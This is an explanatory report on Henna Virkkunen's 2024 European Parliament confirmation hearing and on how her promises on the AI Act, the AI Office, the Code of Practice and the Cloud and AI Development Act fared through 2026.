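# Henna Virkkunen's 2024 European Parliament confirmation hearing and her commitments on AI

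## What was the hearing, and what did Virkkunen set out to do?

On 12 November 2024, two committees of the European Parliament questioned Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, for just over three hours about her proposed role in the European Commission. Its President, Ursula von der Leyen, had picked her as Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, and the post would make Virkkunen responsible for most of the EU's digital policy until 2029. That included the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which had entered into force on 1 August 2024 but whose duties did not yet apply.

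### How Parliament vets a nominee

Each EU country nominates one member of the Commission, and the Commission President assigns the portfolios. A nominee is called a Commissioner-designate until Parliament gives its approval. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) elect or reject the entire Commission, known as the College, in a single vote, so they cannot vote down one nominee. The hearings still matter because a nominee who fails in committee puts the whole College at risk of rejection, and past presidents have replaced nominees to avoid this.

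Before the public hearing, Parliament's legal affairs committee checks the nominee's declaration of interests for conflicts, and the committees that cover the portfolio send a written questionnaire, which Virkkunen answered in October 2024. According to the hearing transcript, the European Parliament's *Confirmation Hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024), Anna Cavazzini, one of the two chairs that evening, read out the criteria at the start. MEPs assess the nominee's general competence, European commitment and personal independence, as well as knowledge of the portfolio and communication skills.

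After the hearing, the committee's coordinators, the MEPs who lead for each political group, meet to decide whether the nominee passes. A political group is a family of national parties, such as the centre-right European People's Party, to which Virkkunen belonged. A nominee passes if coordinators representing at least two thirds of the committee members who belong to a group agree. Parliament's president and the group leaders then declare the hearings closed. Finally, Parliament votes on the whole College by roll call, and approval requires a majority of the votes cast, according to the European Parliament's press release *Hearing of Executive Vice-President-designate Henna Virkkunen* (2024).

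A nominee's promises during the confirmation process have no legal force, but they do go on the record. In their evaluation letter, the two committee chairs, Budka and Cavazzini (2024), pointed to the transcript as reflecting Virkkunen's commitments.

### Virkkunen and her portfolio

Virkkunen, a former journalist, had been an MEP for ten years. Before that she had sat in the Finnish parliament and held ministerial posts covering education and science, public administration and transport. She wrote in her answers to the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate* that she entered politics through the campaign for Finland to join the EU. In Brussels she had worked mainly on industry and digital policy. She had been the industry committee's lead member (rapporteur) on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to remove illegal content and the largest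 ones to assess the risks they pose to society.

Virkkunen's portfolio covered AI, online platforms, telecoms, chips, cloud computing, quantum technology and cybersecurity. She would also guide the work of other Commissioners on defence, migration, internal security and democracy, so MEPs had to divide their attention between AI and all of these other subjects.

### The AI Act as it stood in November 2024

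Under the AI Act, duties grow with the risk of the use. The Act bans a few uses whose risk lawmakers judged unacceptable, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. High-risk systems, those that can seriously affect people, must meet stricter standards and be assessed before they reach the market. At the hearing, Virkkunen gave the examples of systems that decide on job applications, places in education and bank loans. Chatbots and AI-generated images carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other uses carry none. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of these models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The AI Office,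 part of the Commission, is responsible for supervising these models. In November 2024 it was also organising work on a voluntary Code of Practice for their providers.

The bans were due to apply from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for most high-risk systems, were to follow on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a later proposal to postpone the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

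### The evening of 12 November

Cavazzini, who chaired the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), presided with Borys Budka, chair of the committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE). The session ran from 18:30 to 21:43. Virkkunen gave an opening statement of about 15 minutes, and four rounds of questions followed. In the first round, one MEP from each of the eight political groups asked a question and a follow-up. In the second, another 27 questioners had one turn each. Four speakers from invited committees, including civil liberties (LIBE) and legal affairs (JURI), asked questions in the third round, and eight MEPs did so in the last.

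Donald Trump had won the US presidential election a week earlier, and his running mate, JD Vance, had suggested that American support for NATO might depend on how the EU treated Elon Musk's social network, X. Both shaped the evening more than AI did. Of the 47 turns in the transcript, twelve dealt wholly or partly with online platforms: children's safety, addictive design, unsafe goods from web shops, and censorship. Six MEPs mentioned Musk by name. Only four turns were mainly about AI. Henrik Dahl asked about its use in public services, Paulius Saudargas about plans for research, Michael McNamara about competition and facial recognition, and Ilhan Kyuchyuk, who chaired JURI, about copyright. A few others mentioned AI briefly, two of them because of data centres' electricity use.

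MEPs asked only two direct questions about chips, one of them about a postponed Intel factory in Magdeburg, but Virkkunen kept returning to the subject. She called chips perhaps the most urgent sector for Europe's technological independence. The EU wants to make 20% of the world's chips, but she said in Finnish that it makes less than 10%.

Virkkunen devoted three sentences of her opening statement to the AI Act, promising to implement it swiftly and as "an enabler for innovation". She devoted about three times as many to her plans for promoting AI, not counting what she said about cloud computing.

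### An "AI continent"

Those plans were part of a programme of "tech sovereignty", which Virkkunen defined in her written answers as the ability to act independently in a globalised environment while reducing risks from actors that do not share European values. She said twice in the hearing that 80% of Europe's technology comes from outside the EU, but she did not say whether this measured spending, products or patents, so the figure is better read as a slogan than as a statistic. The dependence itself is not in doubt. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) cites a study for ITRE that found American firms dominant in almost all major layers of software. Virkkunen's written answers were more exact than her speech, stating that 8% of EU businesses used AI, 33% used cloud services, and Europe had a third of the data centre capacity of the United States.

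Virkkunen wanted to make Europe an "AI continent", a place to develop AI as well as regulate it. Saudargas said Europe looked more like an "AI-uninhabited island", and she admitted that her list of remedies might sound a little bureaucratic.

Virkkunen's firmest deadline was for the AI Factories, centres built around the EU's public supercomputers where start-ups, researchers and industry can get computing time, data and support for training their own models. She wrote that she aimed to launch at least five within the Commission's first 100 days. This was a safe promise, because seven proposals, backed by 15 member states, had already come in by the time of the hearing. On 10 December 2024, nine days after the new Commission took office, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, selected seven sites. That met her target on paper, although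 selecting a site only starts the work of building or upgrading the machines. Further rounds brought the number of sites to 19 by October 2025.

The Apply AI strategy had no set date. Virkkunen described it as a plan to speed up the use of AI in industries such as cars, pharmaceuticals and robotics, and in public services such as health care. The Commission adopted it on 8 October 2025 and said it would mobilise about €1 billion, largely from existing EU programmes. The strategy sets out funding and support but creates no new legal duties.

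For science, Virkkunen promised to set up a European AI Research Council with the Commissioner for research. She wanted it to pool the best researchers and make Europe attractive to those working elsewhere. In November 2025 the Commission launched a modest pilot under a different name, RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science with €107 million from the EU's research budget. The pilot partly fulfils her promise to "establish" a council.

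### The cloud law

The Cloud and AI Development Act was the largest piece of the programme and the only one of these AI projects that needed new legislation. Training a large model takes a supercomputer or something close to it, but companies usually adapt a model to their business and run it on ordinary rented cloud servers. A handful of mostly American firms dominate the European cloud market. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had recommended such a law in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness.

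Virkkunen's written answers said it should promote energy-efficient computing, prioritise large investments that were the first of their kind in Europe, and make cloud services more secure. She compared its ambition to that of the EU's Chips Act, which she said had drawn around €80 billion of investment into semiconductors. Separately, she promised a common cloud policy for public administrations, with shared tender specifications and an EU marketplace for secure services.

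Virkkunen left unclear how far the law was supposed to favour European companies. When Alexandra Geese, a Green MEP, asked whether it would let European cloud providers thrive, Virkkunen replied that this was "really the main purpose". But in writing she had stressed that Europe should remain open to providers from other countries and reserve "sovereign" solutions for particularly sensitive uses. Marc Botenga of the Left group asked for a timeline and a budget for reducing dependence. She said the investments would cost a lot but gave neither.

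The proposal arrived on 3 June 2026, eighteen months into Virkkunen's term and "after multiple delays" (Jahangir, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, 2026). She had promised a full-scale impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that accompanies a major EU proposal. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of these assessments for the Commission, issued a negative second opinion on this one, but let the department go ahead after a further submission on 30 April 2026 (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

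The law was part of a wider tech sovereignty package, whose other parts were a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). At the hearing, Virkkunen had said she would consider further action on chips and had complained of slow permits in the member states. The chips proposal addresses both points. It would cap permitting at 12 months, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026).

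On cloud services, the Commission wants to bar companies that fail new EU sovereignty criteria from sensitive work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology firms, called the proposal discriminatory on the day it appeared (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso find it too weak in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the organisation Open Future. They argue that public procurement could open the market to more providers, but that the draft treats dependence as an information security risk and is more likely to preserve the status quo. The two complaints are partly compatible, because a foreign provider can lose valuable contracts under rules that leave most of the market unchanged. Much depends on how many contracts count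 as sensitive.

Parliament is now debating this. Euronews reported on 11 November in *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) that MEPs want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow. Parliament's draft report has started a dispute over whether to extend mandatory sovereignty requirements to private companies that run critical services. Connect Europe, which represents telecoms operators, welcomed the report's general direction but urged caution on this point, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. Two years after the hearing, the law that was supposed to bring computing power to Europe's small businesses is still a proposal, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to agree on a text.

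### How the hearing went down

Few people doubted that Virkkunen knew the field. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from her own political group, said she was impressed to see a candidate "who really knows tech". *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment*, an article by the news service Agence Europe, said she had made a good impression on her former colleagues and described most of her answers as clear. She made at least one mistake. According to the transcript, she told MEPs that the information technology sector used about 70% of the world's electricity and that this share was about to double, which is impossible. She may have meant 7%.

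Industry was pleased with the hearing. "It's a thumbs up", said the director-general of DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies. The association liked Virkkunen's promise to list all reporting obligations on her first day in office and her remark that a new act is not always the answer. It also welcomed her statement that most uses of AI carry no risk, which it called a shift in tone after five years of debate in Brussels. It objected only to the prospect of more rules on data and AI, including an AI liability directive, which Virkkunen had not mentioned.

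The most common criticism was that Virkkunen was vague, and MEPs told her so directly. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said she had stayed very vague about which rules she would cut, and Virkkunen then offered the list of reporting obligations and a review of digital rules after one year. Hahn also asked her twice to commit to scrapping two rules for every new one, and got no answer. Matthias Ecke, a German Social Democrat, asked what she hoped to have achieved by 2029, "not only some act and some strategy and some plan". She talked about open-source services and investment but gave no target. Szczepanski's (2024) headline the next morning was *Henna Virkkunen is convincing on form, but unclear on substance*. The law firm Bird & Bird observed in *Key digital takeaways from the hearings of Commissioners* that she had kept closely to von der Leyen's mission letter, the written brief for each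 Commissioner, and had added few details. This was a sensible approach for a nominee who needed votes from several groups, but it left Parliament with fewer commitments to hold her to.

Agence Europe also criticised her for struggling to show she could stand up to the big American platforms. The transcript only partly supports this. Hanna Gedin of the Left asked for a guarantee that the DSA would apply regardless of pressure from Washington, and Virkkunen promised to enforce it fully and with every available tool. She also told several MEPs that everyone doing business in Europe must follow European rules. But she avoided discussing the conflict itself. She never mentioned Musk or X in her answers, and when Hahn raised Vance's threat over NATO, she spoke of good cooperation with the United States and continued dialogue with the companies.

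### Approval

The coordinators had planned to meet at 22:00 that evening, but they did not reach a decision for another eight days. Parliament postponed its verdict on Virkkunen and the other vice-presidents heard that day to give the political groups time to reach agreement, Agence Europe reported. The dispute was over two of the other candidates, not Virkkunen's performance. The European People's Party was holding up Teresa Ribera's approval over the Spanish Socialist's government's handling of the floods in Valencia, while the Socialists objected to a vice-presidency for Raffaele Fitto, an Italian from a party further to the right. Each side could block the other's candidate, so all the vice-presidents had to wait for a common deal.

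The political groups reached an agreement on 20 November 2024. That day, the ITRE and IMCO coordinators, representing at least two thirds of the committee members who belong to a group, found Virkkunen qualified to join the College and to carry out her specific tasks. Budka and Cavazzini informed Parliament's leadership of the decision. The committees on civil liberties, legal affairs, foreign affairs and culture sent favourable opinions. On 27 November, Parliament elected the whole Commission by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions, and Virkkunen took office on 1 December.

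## Did the AI Act take effect on time and as promised?

Only part of the AI Act took effect on time and as promised. The first bans applied on schedule in February 2025, as did most of the duty to disclose and label AI-generated content in August 2026. Virkkunen had relied on the rules for high-risk systems whenever MEPs asked her whether AI was safe. Those rules will start 16 months late for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, and a year late for AI inside products such as medical devices.

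### What she had promised

Virkkunen told MEPs in her opening statement that she would see the Act implemented swiftly and "in a transparent and predictable way", according to the European Parliament transcript. She was more specific in her written answers, where she said she would make sure that the Commission issued guidelines on the banned practices and would monitor how the bans worked from 2 February 2025. She also wrote that there was "no time to lose" on the technical standards that companies would need, and that she would assess how the Commission could deliver them, preferably within the existing standardisation system. She set no date for the standards, and no MEP asked her whether the August 2026 deadline for most high-risk systems would hold.

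At the hearing, Virkkunen presented the high-risk rules as the reason Europeans could trust AI. Pascale Piera, of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, asked how Virkkunen could promote AI for law enforcement without building files on the whole population. Virkkunen pointed to the stricter standards and advance assessment that the Act requires of high-risk systems, but did not discuss police files.

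Henrik Dahl, from Virkkunen's political group, asked how public bodies could adopt AI safely. Virkkunen gave much the same answer, named decisions on social benefits as another sensitive use, and acknowledged that tests of such systems had revealed discrimination. She also seemed to say that people must be able to dispute an AI decision, although her wording in the transcript is garbled. She concluded that the public sector should be "without fear" with the Act in place.

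She also promised less paperwork. Besides the list of reporting obligations, she offered to carry out a "fitness check", the Commission's term for a review of how well a group of laws works together, after one year. She told Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, that the Commission was supposed to cut reporting obligations by 20%, and by more than 30% for smaller firms. Svenja Hahn, who put the target at 25% to 35%, asked what baseline the Commission would use. Virkkunen did not say, and she did not commit to Hahn's "one in, two out" rule.

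Hahn had also asked how she would make the AI Act easier for companies to comply with, but Virkkunen did not mention the Act in her reply. When Arba Kokalari asked about overlapping laws, Virkkunen named telecoms and cybersecurity as the first two areas to simplify. In writing, she had pointed to the coming reviews of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. She did tell Hahn that many digital laws would come up for revision and that some might be too detailed, so she did not rule out changing the AI Act. But MEPs at the hearing had little reason to expect it to be among the first laws she reopened.

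### Bans on time, standards late

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. Virkkunen had kept her promise, but companies got the official explanation only after the rules bound them. The guidelines also could not settle Michael McNamara's worry, raised at the hearing, that governments would use the Act's national security exemption to acquire facial recognition databases built by scraping the internet. Virkkunen had offered to monitor developments in the member states closely, and could have offered little more without changing the law.

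The high-risk rules depended on much more preparation. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but sets no accuracy figure for, say, a program that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards fill such gaps with concrete tests and procedures. Once the EU has recognised a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out for itself what the Act requires, and the authorities may disagree.

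In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that date. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise high-risk systems and the arrangements for approving outside assessors.

The Commission was late too. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but they were still a draft in July, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company unsure whether its product was high-risk therefore had no final guidelines to consult weeks before the rules were originally due to apply.

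### From "no stop the clock" to a postponement

Virkkunen first publicly raised the possibility of delay in June 2025, when she told a meeting of EU telecoms ministers that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards and guidelines were not ready in time. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the idea on 4 July, saying that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause.

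On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules after all. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The package belonged to a wider campaign in which the Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service.

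Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies would have had no fixed start date to plan around and would have had to guess when the Commission would make that decision.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

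Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the official record of that vote. The Council of the EU approved the deal on 29 June (*Voting result*, 2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, and entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Garrigues called this "the very last minute" in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

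Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's flexible start date with fixed dates. They explained in the signed text (Council of the EU, 2026) that delays to standards, guidance and national authorities would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original deadline.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
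| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images made without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

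The AI Act's general application date remained August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Only rules that had been given their own new dates were postponed. The legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) told companies to focus on transparency for the August deadline, including the duty to inform users and mark AI-generated content.

The ban in the last row of the table was added to the Act after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) bans systems intended for making such images. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law by neglecting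 its safeguards, even if it never meant the tool for this purpose. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Most of the other changes lighten the Act:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must take measures to support the development of that knowledge.
- Fewer AI components in products will count as high-risk. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify as a safety component merely because it sits inside a regulated product.
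- Machinery moves almost entirely under its own safety law. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- All small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler quality management system, an option that the original Act reserved for the very smallest.
- A company that decides its system is not high-risk, although it is used in one of the listed areas, must still register it in an EU database but has to supply less information.

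Another change could help people assessed by high-risk AI systems. Checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority usually requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards. It also widens the AI Office's powers over some AI systems.

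### The fitness check

The Commission launched the digital fitness check on 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed the omnibus, and opened a public consultation that ran until March 2026. Virkkunen had told Hahn that she would bring the check to Parliament after one year so that MEPs could see the progress in cutting bureaucracy. When that year ended on 1 December 2025, the consultation was still open and the check had produced no findings.

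At the hearing, Virkkunen said her staff would list the obligations and she would then decide with Parliament which to cut. Instead, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act before it had the results of its own review. This departure from the order she described matters more than the missed date. The high-risk deadline was less than nine months away, which explains why the Commission proposed postponing it before the review was finished. But the proposals to soften the duty on staff training and simplify registration could have waited.

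### Was the delay justified?

Virkkunen had made the best argument for the delay at her hearing. She told Müller that companies need legal certainty before they invest, and said in her closing remarks that the EU could not enforce its laws without clear rules. If the high-risk duties had applied in August 2026, companies would have faced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for failing requirements that still had no agreed tests. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to make a defensible guess about how to comply, but a start-up may leave the market or never enter it.

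Where no harmonised standard exists, the Act requires makers of some biometric systems to use an approved outside assessor. The arrangements for approving assessors were also late, so a maker could have built a good system and still had no lawful way to sell it. People would have gained little from the deadline, because in many countries the authorities meant to enforce it were not ready either.

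One objection to the delay is that it came so late. A company that spent 2025 preparing for the August 2026 deadline bore compliance costs that its competitors could put off until December 2027. It also had to keep preparing until late July 2026, because the old deadline remained law until the new one took effect. This gives companies a reason to delay preparing for the next deadline. Garrigues expected many organisations to have to revisit their compliance plans, which suggests that even well-prepared companies had work to redo.

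The people these systems assess are the most affected. Virkkunen had told Dahl that AI used for recruitment and benefits had discriminated, and offered the high-risk rules as the remedy. The AI Act was supposed to catch such problems before a program reached the market. Data protection and equality law still apply in the meantime, but rejected applicants can use them only if they first suspect that a program was at fault.

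For some systems the gap will last beyond December 2027. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the rules apply can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Under the Council of the EU text, this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A credit-scoring program first sold to a bank in November 2027 could therefore be sold to other banks in 2029 without the assessment Virkkunen described. Developers change software often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to obtain it.

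By November 2025 some postponement was hard to avoid, but the Commission had less excuse for deciding so late. Virkkunen knew before she took office that the standards were urgent, and the Act allowed the Commission to write substitutes, known as common specifications, if the standards bodies failed to deliver. Parliament and the Council listed the common specifications among the things that were late. If the Commission had proposed fixed new dates in the summer of 2025, when it was still denying that there would be a pause, companies would have had the same extra time and far more warning. Virkkunen had promised swift and predictable implementation, but for the high-risk rules it has so far been neither. Parliament and the Council restored some predictability by insisting on fixed dates.

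Those dates could face the same pressure. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for makers of regulated products, a year before the rules for those products apply. Its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for hiring, education and lending take effect.

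## What became of her promises on the AI Office and general-purpose AI?

The AI Office grew to about the size Virkkunen had announced, and the rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on their original dates, which the Digital Omnibus did not change. She had made few other verifiable promises on this subject. The Office is still small for its job, and its first big test, a case involving OpenAI and Anthropic, has barely begun.

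### What the AI Office does

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the AI Office enforces its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission launched the Office in June 2024 inside the department that now reports to Virkkunen. *The European AI Office*, on data.europa.eu, lists six units: one for regulation and compliance, one for AI safety, and four for areas such as robotics, health and innovation policy.

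Staffing matters because providers of the most capable models assess the risks of those models themselves. The AI Office needs staff who can read these assessments critically and test a model if its assessment looks doubtful, but AI companies compete to hire the same people. Without such staff, the Office would largely have to rely on providers' own assessments.

### From 70 staff to 145

Virkkunen gave her one checkable figure in reply to Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, who had asked about staff for enforcing the Digital Services Act. Virkkunen said she had looked up the numbers that day, and she added the AI Office without being asked. She said it had 70 staff and was "supposed to be 130" the next year. She was reporting a plan, and the Commission had already announced a larger team in spring 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more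 than 140*.

The Office had more than 100 experts by mid-2025. That autumn it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 Virkkunen told Piotr Müller in a written reply that the total had passed 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A Commission official told Soares (2026) in July that it was 145 (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office was therefore at or near 130 by the end of 2025, as Virkkunen had said. But growth then slowed, and by the following summer it had not reached the roughly 160 implied by the autumn plan.

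The total also overstates how many people supervise models. In July 2026 the compliance unit had 34 staff and the safety unit 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger oversight, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, nearly three times their combined staff in July 2026. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

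The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote as if these people were already joining. Meanwhile, the Office's workload has grown. Since 2 August 2026, it has also supervised AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

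Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The Office's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal MEP who works on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, now holds it.

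Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire from almost any country, and at least two members of the AI Office moved there that year. The comparison makes the EU look slow, but the two bodies do different work. The British institute studies advanced models and had no AI law to enforce, whereas the Office needs lawyers and case handlers as well as researchers. Touzet advised the Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. That is sensible given the Office's size, but it leaves little capacity to deal with other companies.

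### McNamara's three questions

McNamara also asked the hearing's most detailed questions about general-purpose AI. He asked Virkkunen three in a single turn, and she answered one fairly directly.

He first asked how she would keep existing foundation models, the large models that other companies build on, from stifling competition. He also asked whether she would consider using Article 19 of the Digital Markets Act, which lets the Commission open a market investigation into whether the Act should cover a new type of digital service, or whether new practices by large platforms are unfair or shut out rivals. Such an investigation can lead to a proposal to extend the Act. The question was practical because the Act's list of regulated services has no category for AI models.

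Virkkunen did not mention Article 19 or competition between models in her reply. A few minutes later, Marc Botenga of the Left asked how to stop public money for AI from strengthening the companies that already dominate the market. This time she mentioned the Digital Markets Act, saying that Europe should avoid monopolies and watch for closed ecosystems that hinder innovation, but she did not say whether she would apply the Act to AI models. In November 2025 the Commission opened a market investigation into whether the Act works for cloud computing. The investigation is relevant to AI, which depends on the cloud, but it is not the inquiry McNamara proposed.

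His second question was about the national security exemption and scraped facial recognition databases. Virkkunen offered to monitor the member states and pointed out that the Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk and sets strict requirements for it. Those requirements don't address his question, because the AI Act does not apply at all when a government uses a system exclusively for national security. In that case, neither the requirements nor the ban on scraped databases protects anyone. Monitoring is also a weak remedy, because governments usually keep such uses secret.

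McNamara finally asked whether Virkkunen would work with Parliament to make sure the AI Office enforced the Act effectively and transparently. Virkkunen said she would work closely with the civil liberties and internal market committees, which had set up a joint working group on the Act, co-chaired by McNamara. Virkkunen has kept up some of this contact. On 7 April 2025 she appeared before the internal market committee for their annual dialogue, where MEPs asked her about the AI Act and the Code of Practice, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). By then some MEPs were openly unhappy with how the Code was turning out.

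### The Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves it to the Code of Practice to explain how providers of the most capable models should assess and reduce large-scale risks, which the Act calls "systemic risks". The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts.

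The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a standard form in which providers describe a model, for the AI Office and for companies that build on it.
- **Copyright** sets out what a provider's copyright policy should contain.
- **Safety and security** applies only to the most capable models. Providers commit to assess systemic risks before release, decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

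Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office will mainly check whether it keeps its commitments. The Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

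Nobody named the general-purpose AI Code at the hearing. The only code of practice Virkkunen mentioned there was the one on online disinformation. She referred to the general-purpose AI Code once in her written answers, in the reply on copyright, where she noted that stakeholders were applying the new rules through a code chaired by "leading AI and Copyright academics". She promised nothing about its content or date.

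The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, two days after the hearing, and a second in December. The third, in March 2025, caused the row with Parliament. It listed risks that every provider of a highly capable model would have to assess, such as help with cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. It put risks to fundamental rights and democracy on a second list, which providers only had to consider. Several MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen, arguing that it was dangerous and undemocratic for a voluntary code to narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed.

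The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. The final Code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the rules applied. The MEPs won part of their argument. The Code still names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Companies have more freedom to decide which of these other risks count than they would under a fixed list.

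Twenty-seven companies had signed the Code by mid-September 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed all of it. Musk's xAI, which had merged with X, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has the same legal duties as the others, as does xAI on transparency and copyright.

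Most of the leading Western developers have therefore promised to follow the same set of safety procedures, which is an achievement for a voluntary text. The value of that promise depends on whether the AI Office can tell when a company breaks it.

### Copyright

Virkkunen said more about copyright than about any other question raised by general-purpose AI. Ilhan Kyuchyuk, the chair of the legal affairs committee, asked whether the EU should help rightsholders and AI companies agree on licences or rewrite its copyright rules. She favoured licences for now and encouraged the two sides to reach agreements. She said nobody should build a business on other people's work without compensating them. She also told Emma Rafowicz, vice-chair of the culture committee, that filmmakers needed data on how their work performs on streaming services so they could negotiate better contracts.

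She went further in writing, saying that the Commission should investigate licensing and mediation mechanisms and examine who is liable when an AI system infringes copyright and what legal status its output has. She also promised to work with the Commissioner for culture on an AI strategy for the creative industries.

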